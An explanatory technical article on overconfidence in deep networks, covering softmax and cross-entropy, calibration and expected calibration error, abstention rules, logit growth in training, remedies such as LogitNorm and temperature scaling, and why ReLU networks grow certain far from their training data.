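# Why deep networks give confident but wrong predictions, and what this says about their objective functions and decision rules

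## What a network's confidence is, and how a decision follows from it

A deep network is a mathematical function with millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. Training tunes the weights until the function fits a large set of examples. A deep image classifier takes the pixels of a picture and returns a probability for every class on a fixed list, such as "panda" or "gibbon". The largest of those probabilities is the network's confidence. Low confidence is often a useful warning that an answer may be wrong, but deep networks sometimes assign very high confidence to wrong answers, especially on inputs unlike their training data.

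Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, reported the best-known case of a confident wrong prediction. GoogLeNet, a classifier trained on ImageNet's labelled photographs, classified a photograph of a panda as "panda" with 57.7% confidence. They then shifted the pixel values by about the smallest step that an 8-bit image can record, too small for a person to see, and GoogLeNet classified the result as "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence. It classified the added pattern on its own as "nematode", with 8.2% confidence, so the pattern did not contain a hidden gibbon.

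The example is old, but the weakness remains. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) write in *Position*, a paper on attacks against machine learning, that robustness to such small changes is largely unsolved. In *It Takes Little to Rewrite Perception*, Zhang, Narayan and Sarkar (2026) made Qwen3-VL, an open model that answers questions about images, report a cat where the picture showed a dog. They changed no pixel by more than 1.6% of its range. With changes of that size and full access to the model's internals, they completely swapped one subject for another in 38% of their image pairs.

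### From pixels to an answer

A classifier passes the pixel values through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the results and usually applies a simple nonlinear function. The last layer produces one raw score per class, the logit. A function called softmax then turns the logits z₁, …, z_K into probabilities:

p_k = exp(z_k) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K))

Suppose a classifier for cats, dogs and rabbits produces logits of 2, 1 and 0. Softmax turns these into probabilities of 67%, 24% and 9%. The classifier usually then picks the most probable class, so its answer is "cat" and its confidence is 67%.

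Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so adding 5 to all three changes nothing. Tripling them, to 6, 3 and 0, raises the cat's probability to 95% without changing the answer. Temperature scaling, a way of correcting confidence after training, relies on this effect. Confidence can therefore be high even when the evidence is weak in absolute terms. With two classes, logits of −20 and −25 give 99.3%, exactly as 25 and 20 would. And because the probabilities of the listed classes must sum to one, softmax can't assign any probability to "none of these" unless that is one of the classes.

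### What the training loss rewards

Most classifiers learn by minimising cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct label, averaged over the n training examples:

L = −(1/n) Σ log p(yᵢ | xᵢ)

Here xᵢ is an input and yᵢ its correct label. For the original panda photograph the loss is −log 0.577, or 0.55. For the altered one it is at least 4.96, because the network assigned 99.3% to "gibbon", which left at most 0.7% for "panda". Cross-entropy therefore penalizes a confident error heavily when it occurs on a training example.

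Goodfellow and colleagues built their example by holding the weights fixed and changing the pixels to raise the same loss that training lowers. For each pixel value, they computed the direction in which the loss increases and moved the value one small step ε in that direction. They argue that this works because the steps add up. In a weighted sum over n inputs with weights of average size m, steps that all push the sum in the same direction shift it by εmn. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 input values, so with ε = 0.007 and m = 0.01 the sum moves by more than 10, while random steps of the same size would mostly cancel. The value of m is made up for illustration, and GoogLeNet is not a single weighted sum, but a lead of 5 in the logits is enough for 99.3% confidence.

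None of this means that cross-entropy is a badly chosen loss. It belongs to the proper losses, for which a forecaster does best on average by reporting the true probabilities. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, write the condition as S(Q, Q) ≤ S(P, Q), where S(P, Q) is the expected loss from reporting P when the truth is Q. If equality holds only for P = Q, the loss is strictly proper. Cross-entropy is strictly proper, and so is the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 or 0). The absolute difference looks just as sensible and is not proper at all. Take blurry images of a kind that show a cat 70% of the time:

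| Reported probability of "cat" | Expected cross-entropy | Expected Brier score | Expected absolute error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | 0.61 | 0.21 | 0.42 |
| 0.9 | 0.76 | 0.25 | 0.34 |
| 1.0 | infinite | 0.30 | 0.30 |

Both proper losses are lowest at 0.7. Absolute error keeps falling until 1.0, so a network that minimised it would learn to be overconfident.

Developers of language models now use the same idea. Many reasoning models learn from a reward that depends only on whether the final answer is right, so a lucky guess gets the same reward as an answer the model knew. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) adds a Brier score for the model's stated confidence and proves that the combined reward favours answers that are both accurate and calibrated.

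However, the guarantee from a proper loss concerns only the average loss over the whole data distribution. Training uses a finite sample from that distribution, and a large network can fit the sample so closely that its confidence exceeds its accuracy. The guarantee also does not cover the network's output on inputs that the distribution never produces.

### Calibration

A classifier is calibrated if its confidence agrees with how often it is right. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, define perfect calibration as

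P(answer is correct | confidence = p) = p, for every p from 0 to 1

So of 100 answers at 80% confidence, about 80 should be right. Confidence can take any value in a continuous range, and no finite test set contains enough answers at exactly 0.8137 to check that value. Guo and colleagues therefore sort answers into groups of similar confidence, B₁ to B_M, and compute the expected calibration error (ECE):

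ECE = Σ (|B_m| / n) × |accuracy of B_m − average confidence of B_m|

Consider twenty answers. Ten have confidence 0.9 and ten have confidence 0.6, and in each group six are right. The first group has a gap of 0.3 and the second has none. Each group holds half the answers, so the ECE is 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.15. (Ten answers per group is far too few for a reliable estimate in practice.)

The grouping is necessary because overconfidence in one group can cancel underconfidence in another when all the answers are averaged together. If nine of the ten answers at 0.6 had been right, average confidence and overall accuracy would both be 0.75, even though the ECE would be 0.30.

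A low ECE doesn't make a classifier useful, either. If it had given all twenty answers a confidence of 0.6, its ECE would be zero, but its confidence wouldn't help distinguish the twelve right answers from the eight wrong ones. On familiar data, real networks are usually more confident when they are right. In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (2014), an ImageNet network had a median confidence of 86.7% on the validation images it classified correctly and 33.7% on those it got wrong.

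### Right, calibrated, familiar

Three questions about a prediction are easy to confuse: whether the answer is right, whether the confidence is calibrated, and whether the input resembles the training data.

The gibbon answer is wrong, but one wrong answer doesn't show that GoogLeNet is miscalibrated. Even a perfectly calibrated classifier would get about 7 in every 1,000 answers wrong at 99.3% confidence. Calibration depends on the population of inputs as well as the classifier, so a classifier that is calibrated on one population can be badly miscalibrated on another. Goodfellow and colleagues showed this with handwritten digits, using a larger change that still left the digits readable to people. One of their networks got 89.4% of the altered digits wrong, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

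A network's confidence does not reliably indicate whether an input resembles its training data. Grefsrud, Buanes and Blaser (2025), in *Calibrated and uncertain?*, compared six methods on artificial two-class data for which they knew the true probabilities. All six were well calibrated, but none of the four deep-learning methods became consistently uncertain on points unlike the training data. A familiar input can also be ambiguous, so high uncertainty does not mean that an input is unfamiliar. In *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, Valdenegro-Toro (2026) shows that a network trained on handwritten digits gives high uncertainty to some digits and low uncertainty to some pictures of clothing, which it has never seen. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, distinguish uncertainty about which of the known labels to assign from uncertainty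 about whether the input comes from the training distribution.

An input from a distribution other than the training distribution is called out-of-distribution (OOD), and what a classifier should do with it depends on how the distribution has changed. In a covariate shift, the distribution of inputs changes while the relation of labels to inputs stays the same. In the notation of *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025), P(X) changes and P(Y|X) does not. A blurred photograph of a cat, for example, still shows a cat, so a good classifier should label it correctly, perhaps with less confidence. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) also counts adversarial examples, such as the altered panda, as covariate shifts.

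Showing an airplane to a cat-dog classifier is an example of semantic shift, where the input belongs to a new class. Neither "cat" nor "dog" can be right, and Yang and colleagues hold that the model should make no prediction. Softmax still divides 100% of the probability between the two. Li and colleagues point out that the split may be lopsided if the airplane happens to have a feature that separates cats from dogs. Training did not require the network to learn what distinguishes both animals from airplanes.

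### When to answer and when to abstain

Declining to answer, or passing the case to a person, is abstention. Whether it pays depends on what a mistake costs. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses c points and abstaining earns 0. If the answer has probability p of being right, the expected payoff from giving it is

p × 1 − (1 − p) × c

This is above zero when p(1 + c) > c, so the best policy is to answer only if

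p > c / (1 + c)

A penalty of 1 gives a threshold of 0.5, a penalty of 3 gives 0.75 and a penalty of 9 gives 0.9. With no penalty the threshold is zero, and any guess with some chance of being right beats abstaining. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, propose the same rule for testing language models, starting from the threshold: to make a model answer only above confidence t, charge t/(1 − t) for each mistake. (They print a penalty of 2 for t = 0.75, but their formula gives 3.)

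The derivation treats p as the true probability of being right, but a deployed system has only the network's confidence to use instead. With a penalty of 3 in the earlier example of twenty answers, the rule gives the ten answers at 0.9 and abstains on the ten at 0.6. If the confidence were accurate, the ten answers given would be expected to earn 6 points. In fact six are right and four are wrong, for a total of 6 − 12 = −6, whereas abstaining on all twenty would have earned 0. The rule lost points because the confidence was miscalibrated, not because the rule itself is wrong.

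### Two objectives and a rule

The training objective is the quantity that training minimises or maximises over the training data. For a cat-dog classifier, it might be cross-entropy on 10,000 labelled photographs. An engineer chooses it, and anyone with the code can read it.

The learned objective is the criterion that the trained network's outputs in effect serve. If nearly all the dogs in those photographs stood on grass and nearly all the cats sat indoors, the outputs might track grass more than dogs. The training loss would be low either way, and test photographs from the same source would not expose the difference, but a photograph of a cat on a lawn would. Because the learned objective isn't written down anywhere, researchers have to infer it from the network's behaviour, preferably on inputs where the possible criteria would give different outputs. Goodfellow and colleagues inferred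 something of this kind from adversarial examples. They compared classifiers with excellent test results to a "Potemkin village", a façade, because the classifiers work well on natural images but fail on improbable ones.

The decision rule turns the network's outputs into an action, and different rules can turn the same outputs into different actions. Suppose a car's network puts the probability of a pedestrian ahead at 20%. Under a rule that picks the most probable class, the car drives on. If needless braking has a loss of 1 and hitting somebody has a loss of 100, the expected loss is 0.8 for braking and 20 for driving on, so under a rule that minimizes expected loss, the car brakes.

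A better rule can use only the information in the outputs. OpenAI's *Attacking machine learning with adversarial examples* (2017) discusses a classifier that returns just "airplane" instead of "99.9% airplane, 0.1% cat". Hiding the probabilities deprives an attacker of some clues, but the classifier still mistakes the same images for cats. Abstaining below a threshold helps more, as long as wrong answers have lower confidence than right ones. The gibbon answer, at 99.3%, would pass the threshold for any penalty up to about 141 points.

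## How training on cross-entropy produces too much confidence

Predicting the true probabilities minimizes cross-entropy averaged over the whole data distribution, but not over a finite training set. Once a large network classifies every training example correctly, it can still reduce the training loss by becoming more confident, even if it gets no better at classifying new inputs.

### Larger logits, lower loss

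With two classes, the loss on one example depends only on g, the amount by which the correct class's logit exceeds the other:

loss = log(1 + exp(−g))

When the correct class's logit leads by 2, 4 or 8, the loss is 0.127, 0.018 or 0.0003. Doubling the weights of the last layer doubles every logit, and so every lead, without changing any answer. Gradient descent, the standard training method, adjusts weights in small steps that lower the loss. Once the network gets all its training examples right, gradient descent can always lower the loss further by enlarging the logits. But larger logits raise the loss on new examples that the network gets wrong. If the wrong class leads by 8, the loss is about 8.

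Suppose a network gets all its training examples right but only 90% of new ones, and has the same gap between its two logits every time:

| Logit gap | Confidence | Training loss | Loss on new examples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 88.1% | 0.127 | 0.327 |
| 4 | 98.2% | 0.018 | 0.418 |
| 8 | 99.97% | 0.0003 | 0.800 |

The loss on new examples is lowest at a gap of 2.2, where the network's confidence matches its accuracy of 90%. On the training examples, a larger gap always lowers the loss, so there is no best gap. The network at the bottom of the table is 99.97% confident and always right on its training set, so it isn't miscalibrated there, but the same confidence is ten points too high on new examples.

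The gap grows slowly, roughly like the logarithm of the number of steps, because the push from an example that the network already gets right shrinks roughly as exp(−g). If each step added exactly exp(−g), a gap of 4 would take about 50 steps and a gap of 8 about 3,000. *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues, 2017) proves a result of this kind for logistic regression, a simple classifier that turns one weighted sum of the inputs into a probability. When some weighted sum gets every training example right, no finite weights minimise the loss, and gradient descent makes the weights grow without limit, in proportion to log t after t steps. Meanwhile, their direction slowly approaches the one that separates the classes by the widest margin. Further training can therefore improve the answers even while the loss on held-out data rises, which is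 a good reason not to stop as soon as the training error reaches zero.

Deep networks are harder to analyse, but their logits grow too. *Mitigating Neural Network Overconfidence with Logit Normalization* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2022) tracked a network during training on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The average length of its logit vector (the square root of the sum of squared logits) kept increasing for both CIFAR-10 pictures and unrelated photographs of house numbers. Large logits make calibration worse when confidence is already too high and accuracy does not improve with it, but they are not overconfidence in themselves, as *No Free Efficiency* (2026) points out.

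Noisy labels add to the overconfidence. The blurry images in the earlier example show a cat 70% of the time, but a model with more weights than examples can fit every label exactly, and training then pushes each probability towards 0 or 100%. Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2025), in *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression*, proved that if gradient descent on noisy data stops at the right moment, its predictions approach the true probabilities as the data grow. If it runs to convergence, the test loss is unbounded and the calibration error does not vanish. The stopping time in their proof depends on the true weights, which nobody knows outside a simulation, so engineers have to choose it with held-out data.

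### Better answers, worse probabilities

Guo and colleagues drew wide attention to the problem in 2017. They compared LeNet, a five-layer network designed in the 1990s, with a 110-layer ResNet. Both were trained on CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs in 100 classes. LeNet's average confidence closely matched its accuracy. The ResNet was more accurate, but its average confidence was substantially higher than its accuracy.

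Guo and colleagues then varied the design of the networks. ECE grew substantially when they made a ResNet deeper and when they made its layers wider. Batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside a network during training, made a six-layer network slightly more accurate but worse calibrated. The calibration of the 110-layer ResNet kept improving as they increased weight decay, a penalty on large weights, well past the amount that gave the best accuracy. One would expect this if growing logits cause the overconfidence, since weight decay discourages large logits. However, Guo and colleagues say that they "cannot claim causality", and changing a network's depth or normalisation alters much besides its logits.

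In one of their training runs, they cut the size of the training steps at epoch 250 (an epoch is one pass through the training data), and both the error and the loss on test images dropped immediately. Over the rest of the run, the test loss rose, but the test error fell from 29% to 27%.

*Rethinking Early Stopping* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2025) explains how this can happen by splitting the loss into two parts. The calibration error is how much the best possible relabelling of the outputs would lower the loss. The refinement error is the loss that remains, and it depends on how well the outputs separate the classes. At a gap of 8 in the table above, the loss on new examples is 0.800. Relabelling every 99.97% as 90% would lower it by 0.475, the calibration error, leaving a refinement error of 0.325. In Guo and colleagues' run, the calibration error probably grew faster than the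 refinement error fell.

Berta and colleagues found that the two errors are lowest at different epochs, so stopping training when the validation loss is lowest gives a compromise that is best for neither. They propose choosing the epoch with the lowest loss after temperature scaling, then correcting the confidence.

They also analyze a simple model in which the two classes form overlapping bell-shaped clouds. The length of the weight vector sets the model's "confidence level", and its alignment with the ideal weights sets its "expertise level". The model is calibrated when the two levels are equal, but training doesn't guarantee that they will be. Suppose the ideal vector has length 2 and the learned one has an error of length 1 at right angles to it. This estimation error alone makes the model overconfident, because it raises the confidence level to √5, about 2.24, and lowers the expertise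 level to 4/√5, about 1.79.

This gives some intuition for a result in *Don't Just Blame Over-parametrization for Over-confidence* (Bai, Mei and colleagues, 2021), which proves that logistic regression is overconfident even when its form matches the process that generated the data and the examples far outnumber the weights. So overconfidence doesn't come only from oversized networks memorising the training set.

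### When no adjustment lowers the loss

A predictor can be calibrated without having the lowest possible loss. *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) shows that, for a strictly proper loss, a predictor is perfectly calibrated exactly when no adjustment based only on its output probabilities would lower its expected loss.

In the earlier example, six of the ten answers given at 0.9 were right. Replacing 0.9 with 0.6 lowers their average cross-entropy from 0.98 to 0.67, and a similar adjustment lowers the loss of any miscalibrated predictor. Conversely, if 60% of the answers at 0.6 are right, no other number gives a lower expected loss, because cross-entropy is a proper loss. No real network is perfectly calibrated, so Błasiok and colleagues also prove an approximate version of this result. They allow only adjustments that change smoothly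 with the output, and show that the largest possible reduction in loss bounds the calibration error from above and below.

Minimising a proper loss can fail this test even with unlimited data. In their counterexample, two classes are equally common, and a measurement x is spread evenly between −3 and 1 for the first class and between −1 and 3 for the second. Every x below −1 belongs to the first class, every x above 1 belongs to the second, and in between the two are equally likely. Logistic regression can only fit a smooth S-shaped curve. The curve with the lowest cross-entropy gives the second class a probability of about 79% when x is 0.9, where the true probability is 50%, and about 90% when x is 1.5, where it is 100%. Always answering 50% would be perfectly calibrated but would have a higher loss. Replacing the middle of the curve with 50% and the ends with 0% and 100% would give the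 true probabilities, but logistic regression can't represent that adjustment.

Deep networks can mostly make simple adjustments to their own predictions, since a few extra layers are enough to compute them. Błasiok and colleagues therefore suggest that a well-trained network has already made any easy adjustment that would lower its training loss. To be calibrated on new inputs, it must also have no easy adjustment left that would lower its test loss. Older image classifiers trained repeatedly on small datasets until they fitted them completely, so lowering the training loss no longer reliably lowered the test loss. Many recent models learn from so much data that lowering one is effectively the same as lowering the other. Błasiok and colleagues offer this explanation as a heuristic rather than a theorem.

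### More data, then fine-tuning

The broad pattern fits their account. In *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021) measured the accuracy and calibration of 180 image classifiers from 16 families. Two recent designs, the Vision Transformer (ViT) and the MLP-Mixer, were more accurate and better calibrated than the networks Guo and colleagues had studied.

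A closer test does not support data size as the explanation, though. Minderer and colleagues compared BiT models, which are based on ResNet, after pretraining on 1.3 million, 12.8 million and 300 million images. More data made the models more accurate but had no consistent effect on calibration. For the smaller of two model sizes, the ECE after temperature scaling was 1.85%, 1.82% and 1.85%. Longer pretraining made the models more accurate but slightly worse calibrated. Minderer and colleagues suspect that architecture matters more.

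This evidence against Błasiok and colleagues is weaker than it first appears. After pretraining, every BiT model was fine-tuned (trained further on a specific task) on the same 1.3 million ImageNet images, so the amount of data stayed fixed in the stage where training and test loss can separate again. Berta and colleagues make the general point that models that pass once over a very large dataset tend to be roughly calibrated, while fine-tuning brings back repeated passes over a small one.

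In *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty*, Xie, Tang and colleagues (2026) tracked calibration through training and found that expected calibration error (ECE) was lowest early on, in both image classifiers and language models. Later training raised accuracy only slightly but raised confidence a lot. When they fine-tuned Llama3-8B, an open language model, on multiple-choice science questions, accuracy rose from 93.0% to 93.4% between an early step and a late one, while ECE rose from 2.8% to 6.3%. With Qwen3-8B, another open model, accuracy rose from 95.3% to 96.7% and ECE from 2.4% to 3.1%.

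Their results also make architecture seem less important. They fine-tuned a ViT, from the family that Minderer and colleagues had found well calibrated, on CIFAR-100. It reached 87.6% accuracy with an ECE of 9.6%, about as bad as the 9.2% of a ResNet-50 they trained from scratch on the same images.

How much this matters depends on how accuracy changes along with confidence. Minderer and colleagues compared two BiT models for a user who can abstain at a fixed penalty. The larger model's error rate was 8 percentage points lower, but its ECE was 0.9 points higher. It still gave the user a lower total penalty at abstention rates of up to 70%. Llama gained 0.4 points of accuracy while its ECE rose by 3.5 points, which is a much worse trade.

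### Changing what training rewards

If growing logits cause the trouble, one remedy is to stop them from growing. Wei and colleagues' method, LogitNorm, divides the logit vector by its own length and by a constant τ before computing cross-entropy:

loss = −log softmax(z / (τ‖z‖)) for the correct class

After normalization, every example's logit vector has length 1/τ, which is 25 for the τ of 0.04 used on CIFAR-10. The network can lower the loss only by turning the vector towards the correct class, because lengthening the original vector has no effect on the loss.

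Accuracy was 94.7% with either loss, but confidence separated familiar pictures from unfamiliar ones much better with LogitNorm. Wei and colleagues set a threshold that 95% of CIFAR-10 test images passed and counted how many pictures from six other datasets also passed. The average share fell from 49.5% with cross-entropy to 15.7% with LogitNorm. Small logits alone are evidently not enough to produce this improvement. A plain penalty on the length of the logits made them almost as short as LogitNorm did, but 57.6% of the unfamiliar pictures still passed. The penalty shortened the logits of familiar and unfamiliar pictures about equally, whereas LogitNorm left the unfamiliar ones with much shorter logit vectors.

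Without any correction, LogitNorm raised the ECE on CIFAR-10 from 3.2% to 67%. Since accuracy was near 95%, an error that large has to come from underconfidence. The logit vectors had become so short that softmax spread the probability widely. After temperature scaling, the ECE was 0.41% with LogitNorm and 0.66% with ordinary cross-entropy. LogitNorm therefore made the outputs easier to correct but did not produce calibrated probabilities by itself.

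Label smoothing has a similar weakness. It takes a fixed share of the target probability from the correct class and spreads it over all the classes, so full certainty no longer minimizes the loss on a training example. Minderer and colleagues found that it lowers models' confidence by a set amount, which helps if they were overconfident by about that much. After temperature scaling, the models trained without label smoothing were the best calibrated.

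Xie and colleagues instead use the network's own early predictions as a guide. Their method, EUA-Cal, saves a copy of the model from an early epoch and adds two penalties to cross-entropy for the main training run. The first penalises predictions that move away from the copy's. The second averages the copy's internal features into a typical example of each class, and penalises predictions that differ from those based on an input's similarity to these typical examples. The network therefore keeps some uncertainty about examples that looked ambiguous early in training, but can still reach high confidence on clear ones.

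| Model and task | ECE, cross-entropy | ECE, EUA-Cal | Accuracy, cross-entropy | Accuracy, EUA-Cal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | 3.4% | 0.5% | 94.6% | 94.6% |
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-100 | 9.2% | 1.3% | 76.8% | 77.7% |
| ViT-B/32, CIFAR-100 | 9.6% | 0.9% | 87.6% | 87.5% |
| Llama3-8B, ARC-Challenge (science questions) | 17.2% | 3.6% | 81.3% | 80.9% |

The results depend heavily on when the copy is saved. With a late copy instead of an early one, the ECE was 6.2% for the ResNet on CIFAR-100 and 9.7% for Llama. For Llama on ARC-Challenge, the best copy was the pretrained model before any fine-tuning. The method helps less when the test questions differ from the fine-tuning questions. After fine-tuning on an easier set of science questions, Llama had an ECE of 25% on questions about everyday common sense, and EUA-Cal reduced it only to 12%.

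### How far the loss is to blame

Cross-entropy pushes a network towards certainty. If the network classifies every training example correctly, it can always lower the loss further by becoming more confident. Any other strictly proper loss is also lowest at 100% confidence in this case, so switching to the Brier score would leave the same incentive in place.

How overconfident a network becomes also depends on the optimiser, the algorithm that computes each change to the weights, and not only on the loss. Morosini, Gjika and colleagues (2026), in *Too Sharp, Too Sure*, trained a small network on CIFAR-10 with the same cross-entropy loss and several optimisers. With Muon, the ECE on the training images fell almost to zero while the network became severely overconfident on test images. They trace this to the unusually large gaps that Muon produces between the correct logit and the next-largest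 one. These gaps are harmless on training images because the network classifies them correctly, but it misclassifies some test images, and training does nothing to correct those errors.

The main fault is applying the loss to examples that the network has already fitted. Setting the right confidence requires knowing how often the network will be wrong on new inputs, and a training set that the network already classifies without error doesn't contain that information. This is why changes to the loss alone, such as LogitNorm and label smoothing, can overshoot into underconfidence. The more successful remedies all get the missing information from held-out data. Berta and colleagues use such data to choose when to stop training, temperature scaling uses it to fit its correction, and Xie and colleagues use it to choose which early model to save.

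## What networks output far from their training data

A training loss constrains a network only at the inputs in its training set. Two networks can fit the same data equally well and still give very different outputs elsewhere, because those outputs depend on each network's design and training. For example, in *Exactness at Inference*, Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) trained three small networks to compute x² for x between −3 and 3. The networks differed only in their activation function, the nonlinear function that their layers apply. All three were almost exact within that range but went wrong just outside it.

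One network used ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Outside the training data, its output continued in a straight line. A line that leaves the curve y = x² at x = 3 with the curve's slope of 6 reaches 27 at x = 6, where x² is 36. Another network used the sigmoid, which is flat at both ends, and its output levelled off near 20 on one side and 23 on the other.

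A classifier's confidence depends on the gap between its logits. Researchers have found cases where this gap grows with distance from the training data, so the network becomes certain about inputs unlike any it was trained on. They have also found cases where the gap shrinks and the network becomes unsure, as it should.

### Certainty along a ray

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that the gap between logits grows in ReLU networks. Each ReLU unit either outputs zero or passes its input on. Once we fix which units output zero, the rest of the network only multiplies by constants and adds, so each logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant. The finitely many patterns of zero and nonzero units divide the input space into finitely many flat-sided regions, and each logit has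 this form within each region.

Now take an input x and multiply it by a growing number α. The points αx form a ray from the origin. The regions are convex, which means that a straight line between two points of a region never leaves it, so a ray that has left a region can't return to it. Since there are only finitely many regions, the ray must eventually enter one and stay there. In that last region the logit of class k is

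z_k(αx) = α (v_k · x) + a_k

where the weights v_k and the constant a_k no longer change. The gap between classes j and k is therefore

z_j − z_k = α (v_j − v_k) · x + (a_j − a_k)

The first term grows in proportion to α, so the score of the class with the largest v · x exceeds all the others by a growing margin, and the probability of that class tends to 1.

Suppose there are two classes and the gap grows by 1 for each unit of distance:

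| Distance | Logit gap | Confidence | Confidence with halved logits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 73% | 62% |
| 5 | 5 | 99.3% | 92% |
| 10 | 10 | 99.995% | 99.3% |
| 20 | 20 | 99.9999998% | 99.995% |

Temperature scaling can't prevent the problem because it divides all logits by a fixed number. If that number is two, the network reaches the same confidence at twice the distance. A rule that abstains below some confidence can't prevent it either, because confidence along the ray eventually passes any threshold short of 100%.

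The theorem covers networks with fully connected, convolutional and residual layers, ReLU or leaky ReLU activations, and the usual kinds of pooling. It requires inputs that can grow without limit. It also requires that no two classes have identical weights v in the same region, which Hein and colleagues consider a very mild condition for a trained network. The theorem holds for almost every direction, except those where two classes tie exactly.

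Smoother activation functions don't necessarily help. GELU, common in transformers, is a rounded version of ReLU. Rocha and colleagues' GELU network returned about 1,100 at x = 200 and 1,180 at x = −200, where the correct value, x², is 40,000. These outputs are far too small, but they still grow in proportion to distance. A single GELU unit is flat on one side, but a network usually combines units that face both ways, and 14 of the 15 networks they trained grew without limit in both directions. A classifier whose logits grew like this at different rates would also become certain.

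### Where the growth stops

Some designs do become unsure far from the data. A radial basis function (RBF) network computes its logits from the distances between the input and the training points x_l:

z_k(x) = Σ c_kl exp(−γ‖x − x_l‖²)

Far from every training point, all the terms vanish, the logits are all close to zero and softmax gives every class about the same probability. Hein and colleagues work out how far is far enough. With K classes, every probability is within ε of 1/K once the distance r to the nearest training point satisfies

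r² ≥ (1/γ) log(A / log(1 + Kε))

Here A is the largest total difference between the weights of two classes. With ten classes, γ = 1 and A = 100, a distance of 2.64 is enough to keep every class's probability between 9% and 11%. Finding deep networks with a similar guarantee was left as an open problem.

Layer normalisation is a more common way to stop the growth. It rescales a layer's signals to a fixed average and spread, so magnifying the input has less and less effect on the layers that follow. In *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025) proved that a single such operation keeps the expected output of an infinitely wide network trained to convergence within a fixed bound for every possible input. Without it, some training sets make the output grow without limit. The small networks they tested behaved the same way. They trained some of these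 to predict a structural property of small proteins, then tested them on larger ones. The predictions explained 50% of the variance with layer normalisation and 31% without it. On small proteins the difference was only about two percentage points.

Nearly all transformers contain layer normalisation or a close relative, so the ray theorem doesn't apply to them directly. But bounded logits can still produce excessive confidence. If the gap between logits levels off at 10, the network is 99.995% confident however far the input goes. Rocha and colleagues restrict their claim of unlimited growth to unnormalised networks that predict quantities, partly because a softmax output can't exceed 1. That limit doesn't prevent overconfidence in a classifier, since a probability of 1 is full certainty.

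Pixel values lie between 0 and 1, which limits how far an image can be scaled. To test how much this matters, Hein and colleagues scaled up images of random noise until a network was 99.9% confident. The median scaling factor was 1.5 for a network trained on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and 8.1 for one trained on CIFAR-10. They then moved the scaled images back into the permitted range. On all four datasets they tried, at least 98.7% of these images still received more than 95% confidence. A network can therefore be highly confident about a noise image with valid pixel values, although a camera is unlikely to produce one.

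### Training for low confidence on noise

As a remedy, Hein and colleagues add noise images to the training set and penalise confidence on them. For each noise image, the extra loss is the logarithm of the largest class probability, which is lowest when the network gives every class the same probability. Half of every training batch is noise. Some images are photographs with their pixels shuffled, others have random pixels, and a blur gives both kinds a little structure.

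In a stronger version, called ACET, the training procedure first searches near each noise image for the variant with the highest confidence, changing no pixel by more than 0.3, and then penalises confidence on that. The average confidence of their CIFAR-10 networks was:

| Input | Ordinary training | With noise | With ACET |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 test images | 94.9% | 94.6% | 94.8% |
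| Noise | 82.5% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| Noise altered to raise confidence | 100.0% | 98.5% | 11.2% |
| House numbers | 80.0% | 32.7% | 26.3% |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | 76.4% | 76.1% | 76.4% |
| Photographs of classrooms | 73.8% | 73.5% | 74.5% |

Neither method increased the error rate on CIFAR-10, and ACET solved the problem it trained for. It also carried over to house numbers. On ordinary photographs of other things it achieved nothing, and those are the inputs that a deployed classifier is most likely to meet. (Outlier exposure, a related method, trains on real unfamiliar pictures instead of noise.)

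ACET did not eliminate the ray effect, because the networks still used ReLU. The median scaling factor needed to reach 99.9% confidence rose from 8.1 to 45.3 on CIFAR-10 but stayed at 9.9 on CIFAR-100.

The column for ordinary training shows that the network was far too confident about unfamiliar inputs, but still less confident about them than about CIFAR-10 images, except when the input was deliberately altered noise. The ray theorem does not predict this lower confidence.

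### The drift towards a constant guess

Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, argue that the drop in confidence is part of a general pattern. They hypothesize that as high-dimensional inputs, such as images, become less familiar, a network's predictions move towards its best constant guess, which is the single output that would give the lowest average training loss if used for every input. With cross-entropy, this is the frequency of each class in the training data, so on CIFAR-10 it is 10% for each of the ten classes. With squared error, it is the average of the training targets. With the third loss they used, the Gaussian negative log-likelihood, a network learns to predict a quantity along with a margin of error, and the best constant guess is the average with a wide margin.

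They trained networks on eight datasets and tested each on data that differed from its training set:

- CIFAR-10, tested on corrupted images
- ImageNet, tested on sketches and artistic renditions
- product photographs of furniture and other household items, tested on clip art and other styles
- two collections of ImageNet classes, one of living things and one of objects, each tested on new subtypes of the same classes
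- skin lesions, tested on patients from other countries
- faces labelled with ages, tested on blurred pictures
- Amazon reviews, tested on other reviewers

A test set's unfamiliarity was measured by how easily a simple classifier could be trained to tell it apart from the training data. The more unfamiliar the test set was, the closer the network's predictions were to the best constant guess. The trend held across all three losses.

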